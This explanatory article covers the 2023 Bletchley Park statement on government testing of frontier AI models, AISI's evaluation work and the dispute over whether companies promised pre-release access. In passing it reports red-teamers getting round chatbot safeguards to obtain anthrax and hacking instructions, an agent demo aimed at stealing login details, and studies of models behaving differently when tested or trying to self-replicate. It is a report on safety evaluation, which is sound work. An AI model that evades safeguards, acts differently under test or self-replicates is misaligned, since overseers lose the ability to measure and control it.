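# The Bletchley Park agreement on government testing of frontier AI models before release

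## Background: testing AI models before release, and the Bletchley Park summit

The Bletchley Park agreement on AI testing is a short statement about checking powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before and after their developers release them. Ten countries, the European Union and ten AI developers and cloud firms endorsed it on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, north of London. Its full title is "Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", shortened here to "the testing statement". Ministers presented it as a deal that would let governments examine new models before the public got them. It is not legally binding, and what the companies had agreed to do was soon disputed.

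### Frontier models and how to test them

The testing applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or beat the most advanced models of their day. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which set the definition for the summit, gave as examples the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which were then the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because the definition is relative, testing has to begin again with each new generation of models.

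Nobody knows exactly what a new generation of AI models will be able to do. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text and code, and it develops abilities that no engineer individually programmed. An evaluation is an attempt to find out what the model can do after training. Governments care most about dangerous capabilities, meaning how much a model would help someone do harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon.

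Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) described several ways of measuring this. The cheapest is a set of questions with known answers. AISI tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Such a score roughly measures what a model knows, but it doesn't show that the model could help anyone build anything. Testers therefore also have specialists probe the model at length (red-teaming) and run uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with ordinary tools such as web search. A model adds little danger by providing a recipe that anyone can find with a search engine. In its early work, AISI found that models and web search often gave people similar information. The models were sometimes better at coaching and troubleshooting, but they were also wrong often enough that a novice might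 have ended up worse off.

Testers can also give a model tools and a goal and see how far it gets alone. A demonstration at the summit from the research group METR showed an AI agent told to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from. By spring 2026, models were doing much better in this kind of test. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

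Testing safeguards is a separate exercise, in which testers try to get round the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Before the summit, AISI and the firm Faculty AI got round safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated techniques. In May 2026 The New York Times described an AISI team sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

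Safeguards can make a model's capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer. They therefore like to have a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, only the developer can supply that version. Which version the developer provides, and for how long, can determine how useful a test is.

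Even a thorough test cannot prove a model safe, because a different tester, or one with better tools or more time, might draw out a dangerous ability that the first tester missed. AISI has studied how tests can underestimate models' abilities since its founding, and it now also studies whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

### Why the moment of release matters

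If tests find a problem before release, the developer can delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that it feared could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. After release, it has fewer options. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still patch or withdraw it, but people will already have used it. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards with further training, and nobody can recall the copies. But testing before release takes time when the developer is in a hurry to launch.

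Some harms only become visible in use, so AISI planned from the outset to study effects such as bias and manipulation partly through usage data and incident reports after launch. At the summit, others suggested that governments should test models much earlier, during training.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, justified government testing in his closing speech by saying that, until then, only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). This was a slight overstatement. AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledged that a small number of private organisations also evaluated the most advanced systems, although the big companies did most of the work internally, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. The government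 also argued that testing whether a model would help with a weapon can require very sensitive knowledge, which officials hold and private testers mostly lack. This seems the better argument for a state tester in particular, since a good private auditor could in principle solve the problem of companies testing their own models.

### The summit of 1–2 November 2023

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. They included representatives of China, which Sunak had invited against some people's advice.

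On the first day, delegates held roundtables on the misuse of frontier AI, sudden leaps in capability, loss of human control and effects on society such as election disruption. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union also adopted the Bletchley Declaration; New Zealand added its name in October 2024. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They held that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, including through testing, and they spoke of building up testing tools and public expertise. They did not assign anyone to examine particular models, before or after release, and no company was a party to the Declaration.

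The summit's second day was smaller and closed. The UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed only "a small group of governments, companies and experts" meeting with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her international counterparts. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) described two sessions for Sunak's group, one for governments and international bodies on priorities for the next five years and one with the AI companies. The testing statement came out of the talks with the companies.

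The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not name China as a participant, nor India, Brazil or most of the other countries behind the Declaration. No Chinese developer took part either. Sunak spoke of an agreement among "like-minded governments" and companies, and the arrangement has not expanded beyond that group. AISI has recently evaluated the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but these are open-weight models, which a tester can download after release without the developer's cooperation.

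Some participants wanted much more than the statement offered. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas left for later summits. One was that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, which would create "gates" for it to pass before deployment. Several people also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing.

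### AISI and its American counterpart

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The New York Times traced its origin to a meeting that year at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised "even them". On the second day of the summit, the government made the Taskforce permanent under its new name, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to have tests ready before the release of the powerful models that ministers expected in 2024.

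The government limited the role of the new body, AISI, which would not act as a regulator, certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations do not give a pass or fail, and a worrying result places no condition on a launch, which remains the developer's decision. AISI described itself in 2024 as "a secondary check".

AISI also cannot compel a developer to submit a model. In the institute's founding document, the government acknowledged that the work would depend on access to frontier systems, but promised only to seek that access from the companies. According to The New York Times, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are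 safe, and called for statutory powers. One argument for the voluntary approach is that companies may be more willing to give access to a tester that cannot block a launch, but this leaves the tester dependent on their goodwill.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because AISI publishes only some of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI said it had evaluated more than 30 models since its founding and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. It has also never set out to test every model. In early 2024 it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, so it chose among them by estimating their risk from signs such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

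The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. It remains part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, and by October 2026 it reported over 100 technical staff. The New York Times reports £360 million in government backing but doesn't say over how many years. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American body's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year for AISI, so £360 million would last about six years.

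The American body started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and it kept that name through most of the later events. It is now called CAISSI, as shown on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October 2026, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), two weeks after President Trump ordered the replacement of the term "artificial intelligence".

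The main episodes in the history of the arrangement are these:

- **June 2023:** Sunak announces that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic will give Britain early access to their models.
- **2 November 2023:** Governments and companies endorse the testing statement, and AISI opens.
- **Winter 2023–24:** AISI runs its first tests while the terms of access are still unsettled.
- **2024:** Press reports suggest that AISI is getting less access than ministers had announced.
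- **Late 2024:** AISI and its American counterpart test new models together.
- **2025:** Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sets off an argument about what "before release" means.
- **2025–26:** Developers give AISI deeper access for some tests.
- **September 2026:** The White House asks developers to hold new models back from British testers.

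## What the statement of 2 November 2023 says

The testing statement runs to fewer than 1,000 words and has no signature block. The UK government issued it as a "Statement by the Chair", so it is the host's account of what the participants recognised, acknowledged and planned in a closed session. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, who covered the summit for Reuters, described it as a summary of the discussions. Others read it as something closer to a contract. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, for example, referred to "signatories" and said that government officials would examine the companies' models. The statement could well lead to such examinations, but it does not promise them.

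### The participants

The government side consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. A footnote extends "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their legal powers, so the clauses about governments apply to the EU within its powers.

The industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These are ten names but arguably nine companies, because Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. A later UK government report on AISI's work also mentions nine companies. Pinsent Masons listed nine names, omitting xAI.

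China is not on the list. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, signed the Bletchley Declaration on Wednesday, but China was not present on Thursday, according to a report carried by Rappler. Fortune (2023) quoted Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, as saying it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries. When reporters asked Sunak why China had no part in the talks on testing, he said Britain's policy was to engage with China where possible while protecting itself against risks. As a result, the statement does not cover how anyone would test a Chinese model before its release.

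### Who undertakes what

The statement does not contain the words "agree", "commit" or "shall". The table lists the statement's main clauses in order, with the wording that shows how firmly each participant took on the task.

| Who | What | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | Bring governments and their developers together to test the next generation of models | "recognised the importance" |
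| All participants | Have the risks of new models rigorously assessed before and after deployment | acknowledged as "critical" |
| Developers | Devise and conduct safety testing | "have responsibility" |
| Governments | Set the overall framework for AI in their countries, including standards | "have a responsibility" |
| Governments | See that external evaluations happen for frontier models developed in their countries | "recognise their increasing role" |
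| Governments | Invest in public testing capacity and safety research | "plan, depending on their circumstances" |
| Governments | Share results with other countries where the model will be deployed | "will plan", where sharing is safe, secure and appropriate |
| Governments | Develop best practices, shared methods and, in due course, shared standards | "will plan" |
| Britain | Build AISI's evaluations process in time for the next generation of models | "first milestone" |
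| All participants | Work together to put the session's outcomes into practice | "shared ambition" |

Government lawyers choose such words to show whether a text is binding. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, presented at a workshop in Vienna, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer and consultant to Britain's Foreign Office, set out the British convention. A treaty uses "parties", "agree", "undertake" and "shall", while a non-binding text uses "participants" and "will". Australia, one of the governments at Bletchley, follows much the same practice. DFAT's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, the foreign ministry's guidance for officials, describes non-binding texts as political commitments that create no legal rights or obligations. The British government doesn't have to notify Parliament of such texts, according to the UK Parliament's guide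 to procedure.

By this convention the testing statement is plainly non-binding, and some press reports described it that way at the time, including Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*. It is also loose for a non-binding text. The model memorandum in DFAT's guidance sets out what the participants "will" do and has paragraphs on duration, termination and disputes. The testing statement has none of those paragraphs, and in most of its clauses governments only "plan" or "will plan" to act. A government could therefore satisfy the literal wording on sharing test results by drawing up a plan and then shelving it.

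The clause on investment is looser still, since "depending on their circumstances" would allow a government to spend nothing. The governments differed in how much they meant to do. In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) published short statements from all the participating governments except South Korea's. Singapore said it had agreed to work directly with Britain on tools for evaluating frontier models, through a partnership between its media development authority and AISI. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of AISI's foundation and looked forward to exploring cooperation. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability."

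Summaries of the statement tended to use firmer language than the statement itself. The UK government's web page introducing it, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), says that the countries and industry leaders "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. In the statement, they recognise the importance of bringing governments and developers together to do so. Three months later, the AI Safety Institute returned to the softer wording, writing that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating". Ministers described the deal in firmer terms, and the dispute over what the companies had promised grew out of that difference.

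### What the companies took on

Only one sentence is specifically about what developers have to do. In it, the participants acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing "through evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures". They also noted that developers have the technical means to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. All of this describes a company testing and repairing its own model. "Transparency" might include giving outsiders some information, but it is hard to read it as a promise to hand over an unreleased model.

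The companies are also among "the participants", so the more general clauses cover them. They acknowledged that rigorous assessment before deployment is critical, highlighted the "mutual benefit" of international collaboration on external pre-deployment evaluation, and shared the ambition of putting the session's outcomes into practice. A company that refused all outside testing would have trouble reconciling that with what it endorsed at Bletchley, but it would not have broken a specific undertaking, because the statement contains none for companies.

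Someone drafting a working arrangement for testing would have had to settle several matters on which the statement is silent:

- No company undertakes to give a model to a government or to any other outside tester.
- There is no deadline for access and no notice period before a launch. A tester might get a model three months ahead or the evening before.
- The level of access is open. The tester might get a helpful-only model with technical support from the developer, or it might get the finished chatbot that customers will use.
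- No clause names who will test a given company's models. AISI appears as Britain's contribution to the effort, with no right to receive anything.
- There is no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, for deciding which models count as "frontier" or "next generation".
- A bad result has no consequence. The developer doesn't have to delay the launch, fix the problem or tell the public.
- There is no penalty for staying out, and no body that could rule on a complaint.

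Suppose a company tests a new model itself, launches it, and gives AISI access a week later. AISI can still test the model after deployment, but it has missed the test before deployment, which the participants said should also happen. No sentence in the statement required the company to supply the model sooner. Or suppose the company gives access before launch, but only for two days and to a version that refuses every question about pathogens, so testers learn little about its knowledge of the subject. The company and the government could still accurately call this testing before release.

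Eleven governments and ten firms agreed the text in a day, so it was unlikely to contain much of this detail. A statement of principles can still be useful if the parties go on to fill in the terms. In *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, lawyers at Bird & Bird described the statement as a "broad framework" and expected technology companies to want to know exactly how AISI meant to test their systems.

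The American government had set firmer terms the same week, at least for its own companies. President Biden's executive order on AI required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The order covered the developers' own test results, but it did not give officials a right to test the models themselves.

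### Models developed at home and models deployed abroad

In the statement's most consequential clause, governments recognised a role in seeing that external evaluations take place for frontier models "developed within their countries". The role therefore belongs to the government of the country where the developer builds the model. The statement's opening sentence similarly pairs governments with "actors developing AI within their countries". The British government's press release omitted this link when it paraphrased the clause, stating only that governments have a role in seeing that external testing of frontier models occurs.

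The home government's role is to see that an external evaluation happens, not necessarily to carry it out. An external evaluation is one done by any body other than the developer, so a government could leave the work to a private laboratory. Governments act under their "locally applicable legal frameworks", so the statement gives them no powers beyond those in their own law. They work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". They also take account of established international standards "where possible", though the participants were still only planning to work towards shared standards for testing.

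In practice this put most of the responsibility on the United States, because eight of the ten firms were American. Mistral AI was French, which gave France a role and perhaps the EU as well. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London but an American owner, and the statement has no rule for where such a company "develops" a model that teams in two countries have worked on. The other seven countries had none of the listed firms, so the clause had little effect on them.

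A second sentence preserves the existing powers of countries where people will use a model built elsewhere. The home-government clause is "without prejudice to" the responsibilities and powers of those countries' governments to protect their citizens against critical risks to national security, safety and society. In legal usage, this means that the clause leaves those responsibilities and powers unchanged. A country that already has the legal power to demand a test or block a product keeps it, but the reservation doesn't give that power to a country that lacks it.

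If an American company trains a new model in California and plans to launch it in the United States and Britain on the same day, which country does the statement entitle to test it?

The United States is the company's home government, so its recognised role is to ensure that somebody outside the company evaluates the model. It can do the evaluation itself, leave it to a private body or bring in another government. It has no new right to demand the model from the company.

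Britain, as the country of deployment, has several weaker options. The United States may invite it to take part in testing, as a government with aligned interests and relevant capabilities. AISI would make Britain a strong candidate on capabilities, but the words "as appropriate" leave the choice to Washington. Britain may also receive the results of an American test, because governments plan to share outcomes with countries where the model will be deployed. That clause covers only the outcomes, not the model, and sets no date, so the results could arrive after the launch. Britain also keeps whatever powers it has under its own law, but in November 2023 it had no law requiring a developer to submit a frontier model for testing. A week before the summit, Sunak had said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

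Britain can still test the model if the company agrees. The statement doesn't forbid this, and the participants' general support for collaboration encourages it, but AISI has to obtain the company's consent separately. The home government could also press the company to refuse, and the statement has no clause against that. This became important in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers.

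Britain's role in testing depends on where the model was developed. If Google DeepMind built it in London, Britain would have a good claim to be the home government, and the United States would rely on invitations and shared results. If the developer were Chinese, there would be no participating home government, and Britain would have only its own law and whatever it could learn once the model was available.

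Most countries are in Britain's position or a worse one, because they use frontier models without building them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. As of July 2026, none outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues write that such states face companies they can neither license nor tax. The reservation for countries of deployment therefore preserved powers that most of these countries didn't have.

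### What is definite

The participants clearly acknowledged that developers' own tests are not enough and that governments have a part in getting outsiders to evaluate frontier models. This was a real change of position for Britain, although the statement did not regulate the models. Britain's white paper on AI regulation, published only eight months earlier, had proposed to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and had called specific regulatory action on foundation models premature, as Ritchie and colleagues describe.

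The statement also says clearly that external tests of frontier AI models "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". In broad terms, it says the tests should look for harmful capabilities, especially those bearing on national security, the safety of the population and significant harm to society. A government that tested models only before release, or only afterwards, would not meet this standard. The statement is weak because it says only that the tests "should" happen and makes no one responsible for making testing before deployment possible.

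Britain made the firmest promise in the document, that AISI would be ready to test the next generation of models, including any that developers released in 2024. This is the only task in the statement with a date. It gave AISI at most fourteen months to prepare for the 2024 models, and as little as two for any that came out in January.

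## Whether the companies promised access

The testing statement contains no promise to hand over a model, so any such promise by a company was made elsewhere, in private talks or in an unpublished text. British ministers and officials said several times that companies had agreed to something like this, but the companies said very little about it. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it begins more than five months before the summit.

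### The Downing Street meeting and the June announcement

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to give his government access to their latest models before release, so that its new taskforce could test them for dangers. The account was published about twenty months after the meeting and was based partly on two people who knew what had happened there.

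The joint statement that Sunak and the three executives issued that day doesn't mention access to models. In the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the executives agreed only to "work closely with" the taskforce and to help Britain's approach keep up with the technology. This isn't strong evidence against TIME's account, because the two sides may have left out an agreement whose wording they hadn't settled.

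Sunak (2023) made the public announcement nineteen days later in *PM London Tech Week speech*, saying that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access would help the government build better evaluations and understand what the models could do.

"Committed" is a strong word, and TIME reports that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies, so they presumably accepted it. The rest of the sentence is vague. "Early" access probably means access before the public gets a model, but "priority" access could mean getting a model that is already on sale ahead of other customers. A company could meet the commitment by offering either. Sunak didn't say which models the commitment covered or how long before a launch the government would get them.

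At the time, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) and Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* both pointed out that it was unclear what the companies would share. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was also still working out what the agreement meant after Sunak had announced it. The government later asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused. Since the two sides were arguing about what kind of access Britain would get, both probably thought they had agreed to some.

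### What the companies published before the summit

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas she asked about, which included evaluations, information sharing and the security of model weights. Access for government testers was not a separate area, although information sharing was partly about giving governments a better view of frontier models. Six companies published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's list later included a seventh, Inflection. Neither list includes Mistral or xAI.

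A company that had promised Britain early access in June had an obvious opportunity to repeat the promise here.

Google DeepMind came closest to promising access. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) mentions collaboration with the taskforce "on structured model access for selected researchers" and on evaluations. Structured access normally means that outsiders can use a model under controlled conditions, such as through an online interface, without receiving a copy of it. The company thus confirmed in writing that it was working with Britain on access. But it didn't say that the models would be unreleased, and "selected researchers" might mean government testers or academics.

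OpenAI (2023) described outside testing before release in some detail, but not testing by the British government. Before it launched GPT-4, outside specialists examined whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, received early access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and found early versions ineffective at this. OpenAI also said it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an online interface so that it kept control of the weights. The document was an update on voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July, announced by the White House, which may be why it doesn't mention Britain's taskforce.

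Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* says the company first sent its answers to the government in a letter dated 5 October. The section on testing, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, names ARC and a Stanford University benchmarking project as outside evaluators, and mentions a contractor hired to test for misuse relevant to national security. Anthropic wanted democratic governments to play a larger part in testing, but it singled out NIST, the American standards agency, for more funding. It did not offer Britain access to its models in that section.

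These documents make it harder to believe that the three companies had firmly promised to submit every new model before launch, because in them the companies were describing their safety practices to the government that would have received the models. The documents are weaker evidence against a looser understanding, which a company might have preferred to keep private until it knew the terms.

### What ministers and officials claimed

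A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" and that no other country had this. But he presented testing systems with partners before release as a "vision" and an "ultimate goal".

In his closing speech on 2 November, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release, and he said it rested on a series of principles. This is a generous but recognisable description of the testing statement. He then welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". Nothing in the testing statement corresponds to this. Either the companies had told him something more in private, or he was overstating what they had endorsed. He didn't name the companies or explain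 how the access would deepen.

Sunak also had a political reason to make the deal sound firm. Earlier that day, according to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak*, the opposition Labour Party had said it would legally require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release. A voluntary deal that achieved the same thing would have been a good answer to Labour. UKTN could not tell whether Sunak's agreement was voluntary or binding. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported that the firms had agreed to have their models vetted before release, and many people would have understood the speech that way.

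In the accompanying UK Government press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak hailed a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. In the milder text around his quotation, officials wrote that governments and companies recognised that both "have a crucial role to play" in testing. The press release also quotes Hassabis, who was "excited" about AISI, and Amodei, who looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither offered it access to a model.

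Anthropic gave a fuller account three days later in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), writing that experts at the new institute had already been privately testing frontier models "from labs including Anthropic". This confirms from the company's side that Britain had some access by the summit, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the models were unreleased. The post discusses the Bletchley Declaration, the planned scientific report and the new institutes, but it doesn't mention any agreement on testing, which would be odd if Anthropic thought it had just made an important new promise.

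Donelan's department made the strongest official claim on 9 November, in a written statement to the House of Commons. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Britain had welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with AISI "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". The statement deserves more weight than a speech because ministers must correct errors in what they tell Parliament. However, it names no companies, and a commitment to work with AISI to allow for testing is a little weaker than a commitment to supply the models. The department also reported that participating companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, which a company could have done by hiring a private evaluator.

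In *AI Safety Institute* (February 2024), Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, similarly wrote that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. He added that companies had agreed at Bletchley that "governments should test their models before they are released", and that AISI had begun putting this into practice. A company can agree to this without promising its next model to a particular government by a particular date. But Hogarth ran the body asking for the models, so he was well placed to know what the companies had said. The trade body techUK repeated his account in its *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), giving Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of companies that had agreed.

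By May 2024 the wording was weaker. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, Hogarth wrote that eleven countries and the leading companies, "including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI", had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". The phrase doesn't specify testing before release or by governments. The institute's web page *First AI Safety Summit* is weaker still, describing leaders and companies as agreeing on "the importance of testing".

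This should not be read as a retraction, because in the same May report Hogarth refers to "the testing agreement at Bletchley" and to companies' "real engagement" with AISI's testing before deployment. The press had reported by then that some companies were not providing access, and he may have been tactful towards companies whose cooperation AISI needed.

### How many companies

Accounts differ on how many companies made the promise, from three to ten. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed four and said they made the commitment before the summit. Quartz reported that the companies agreeing to deepen access included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection. Another press account of the speech gave the number as eight but listed nine names.

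| Number | Companies | What they reportedly agreed to | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | "Early or priority access" to models | Sunak, June 2023 |
| Four | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic | Access for AISI before release | Ada Lovelace Institute, May 2024 |
| Nine | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Testing by government agencies before and after deployment | Pinsent Masons, after the summit |
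| Nine | Not named | Working with governments on tests before and after release | Hogarth, February 2024 |
| Ten | The same nine names and xAI | Recognising the importance of collaborating on tests | UK government, November 2023 |

The higher numbers probably all come from the testing statement's list of participants. They vary depending on whether xAI is included and whether Google and its subsidiary count as one company or two. The people who gave these numbers were therefore mostly counting endorsements of the statement, and they offer no separate evidence that eight or nine companies promised access.

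The lists of three and four companies are a different case, because they refer to commitments made before the summit. Three of the four companies on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list are also on Sunak's, if the institute's "Google" means Google DeepMind. The fourth is Microsoft, and the institute didn't say where or when Microsoft had made its commitment.

### A private promise, an overstatement or a useful ambiguity

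In 2024, as reports spread that companies had not given AISI the expected access, people who follow AI policy argued online about whether any company had broken its word. Some believed there had been a real commitment whose details had stayed private. One had heard this from many people in the field, including some at AISI. Another thought the companies had very likely at least agreed verbally to work with governments on testing before release, given what Sunak and his officials had said in public. In their replies to the press, the companies didn't dispute that there had been an agreement, which would have been the easiest defence if there had been none. TIME's later reporting on the Downing Street meeting considerably strengthens the case that there was a commitment, as does the negotiated wording of the June announcement.

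The sceptics pointed out that nobody could produce the commitment. Almost every firm description of it came from the British government, and Sunak had an incentive to claim more success than he had achieved. One participant suspected that the supposed informal agreement was just the summit session that had produced the testing statement. The companies' silence looks more significant because Altman publicly announced in 2024 that OpenAI would give the American institute early access to its next model, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In August of that year OpenAI and Anthropic both signed agreements with the institute on access before deployment, according to TIME, so both were evidently willing to make such a promise in writing once they had agreed terms.

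The sceptics also worried that companies would have less reason to keep their actual promises if critics attacked them for breaking promises they had never made.

It's also possible that the two sides agreed on wording that each could interpret differently, and that neither was in a hurry to clarify it. Sunak got something to announce in June and again in November. The companies got credit for cooperating, stayed on good terms with a government that had said it wouldn't rush to regulate, and kept control over what they would hand over and when. Officials also had a reason not to press for precision. TIME reports that, after the dispute over weights, they thought it much more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Both sides could have accepted a phrase like "early or priority access" without lying, before they had worked out what it covered.

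Much of the online argument was about whether the companies should have cleared up the confusion. Critics said the companies must have known that many people, including some in government, believed they had promised to submit their models. They argued that a company behaves badly if it lets such a belief stand and later points out that it never technically said so, even if it hasn't broken an explicit promise. Others replied that a public correction was difficult because the companies were still negotiating the commitments with the new institutes, and because it would have meant contradicting a prime minister. One person objected that nobody has a duty to rebut everything that others make up about them, but accepted a narrower duty not to cultivate ambiguity about a commitment with the aim of backing out later.

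The point about negotiations seems reasonable for the first few months but gets weaker after November 2023, when the government had told Parliament that the commitments existed. A company could have said, without embarrassing anyone, that it supported testing before release and was still discussing the terms. Anthropic did roughly this in spring 2024, when its co-founder Jack Clark said it was working with AISI on how such testing might be done. It's hard to tell from outside whether the other companies kept quiet out of calculation or because they saw nothing to gain from speaking.

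### Which companies, and what they probably promised

The evidence suggests that Google DeepMind and Anthropic did make a commitment, but that its terms were ambiguous. Their chief executives were at the Downing Street meeting, Sunak named both companies in June, and each later referred in writing either to working with British testers on access to its models or to tests already under way. They probably promised early or privileged access in general, and may well have accepted that this would include some unreleased models. The evidence is not enough to show that either company promised Britain access to every new model before launch.

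OpenAI is probably in the same position, but the evidence depends more on what others reported. Altman was at the meeting and Sunak named the company, and there is no sign that OpenAI objected. Its summit policy doesn't mention British access. Its endorsement of AISI, which Hogarth reprinted, praises the institute's work but doesn't mention OpenAI's models.

The evidence that Microsoft promised access is thin. It consists of the Ada Lovelace Institute's list and a quotation in Hogarth's report from Brad Smith, the company's president, that Microsoft was "committed to supporting the new Institute". That support need not have included handing over a model. For Inflection there is little evidence beyond the report in Quartz, which may only reflect Sunak's general remark about the companies present.

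Amazon Web Services, Meta and Mistral endorsed the testing statement, but the only evidence that they promised access is the government's descriptions of the companies as a group. For these three, the government seems to have used "commitments" to describe a statement of principle. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said in spring 2024 that its main relationship was with the American institute, which suggests Meta did not think it was obliged to give the British one access to its models.

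xAI is the most doubtful case. UKTN included it among the companies that had granted Britain "privileged access", but Sunak's speech didn't name it, and some of the lists from the time leave it out altogether. The company was only a few months old and released its first model, Grok, just after the summit.

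## The first tests and the unsettled terms of access

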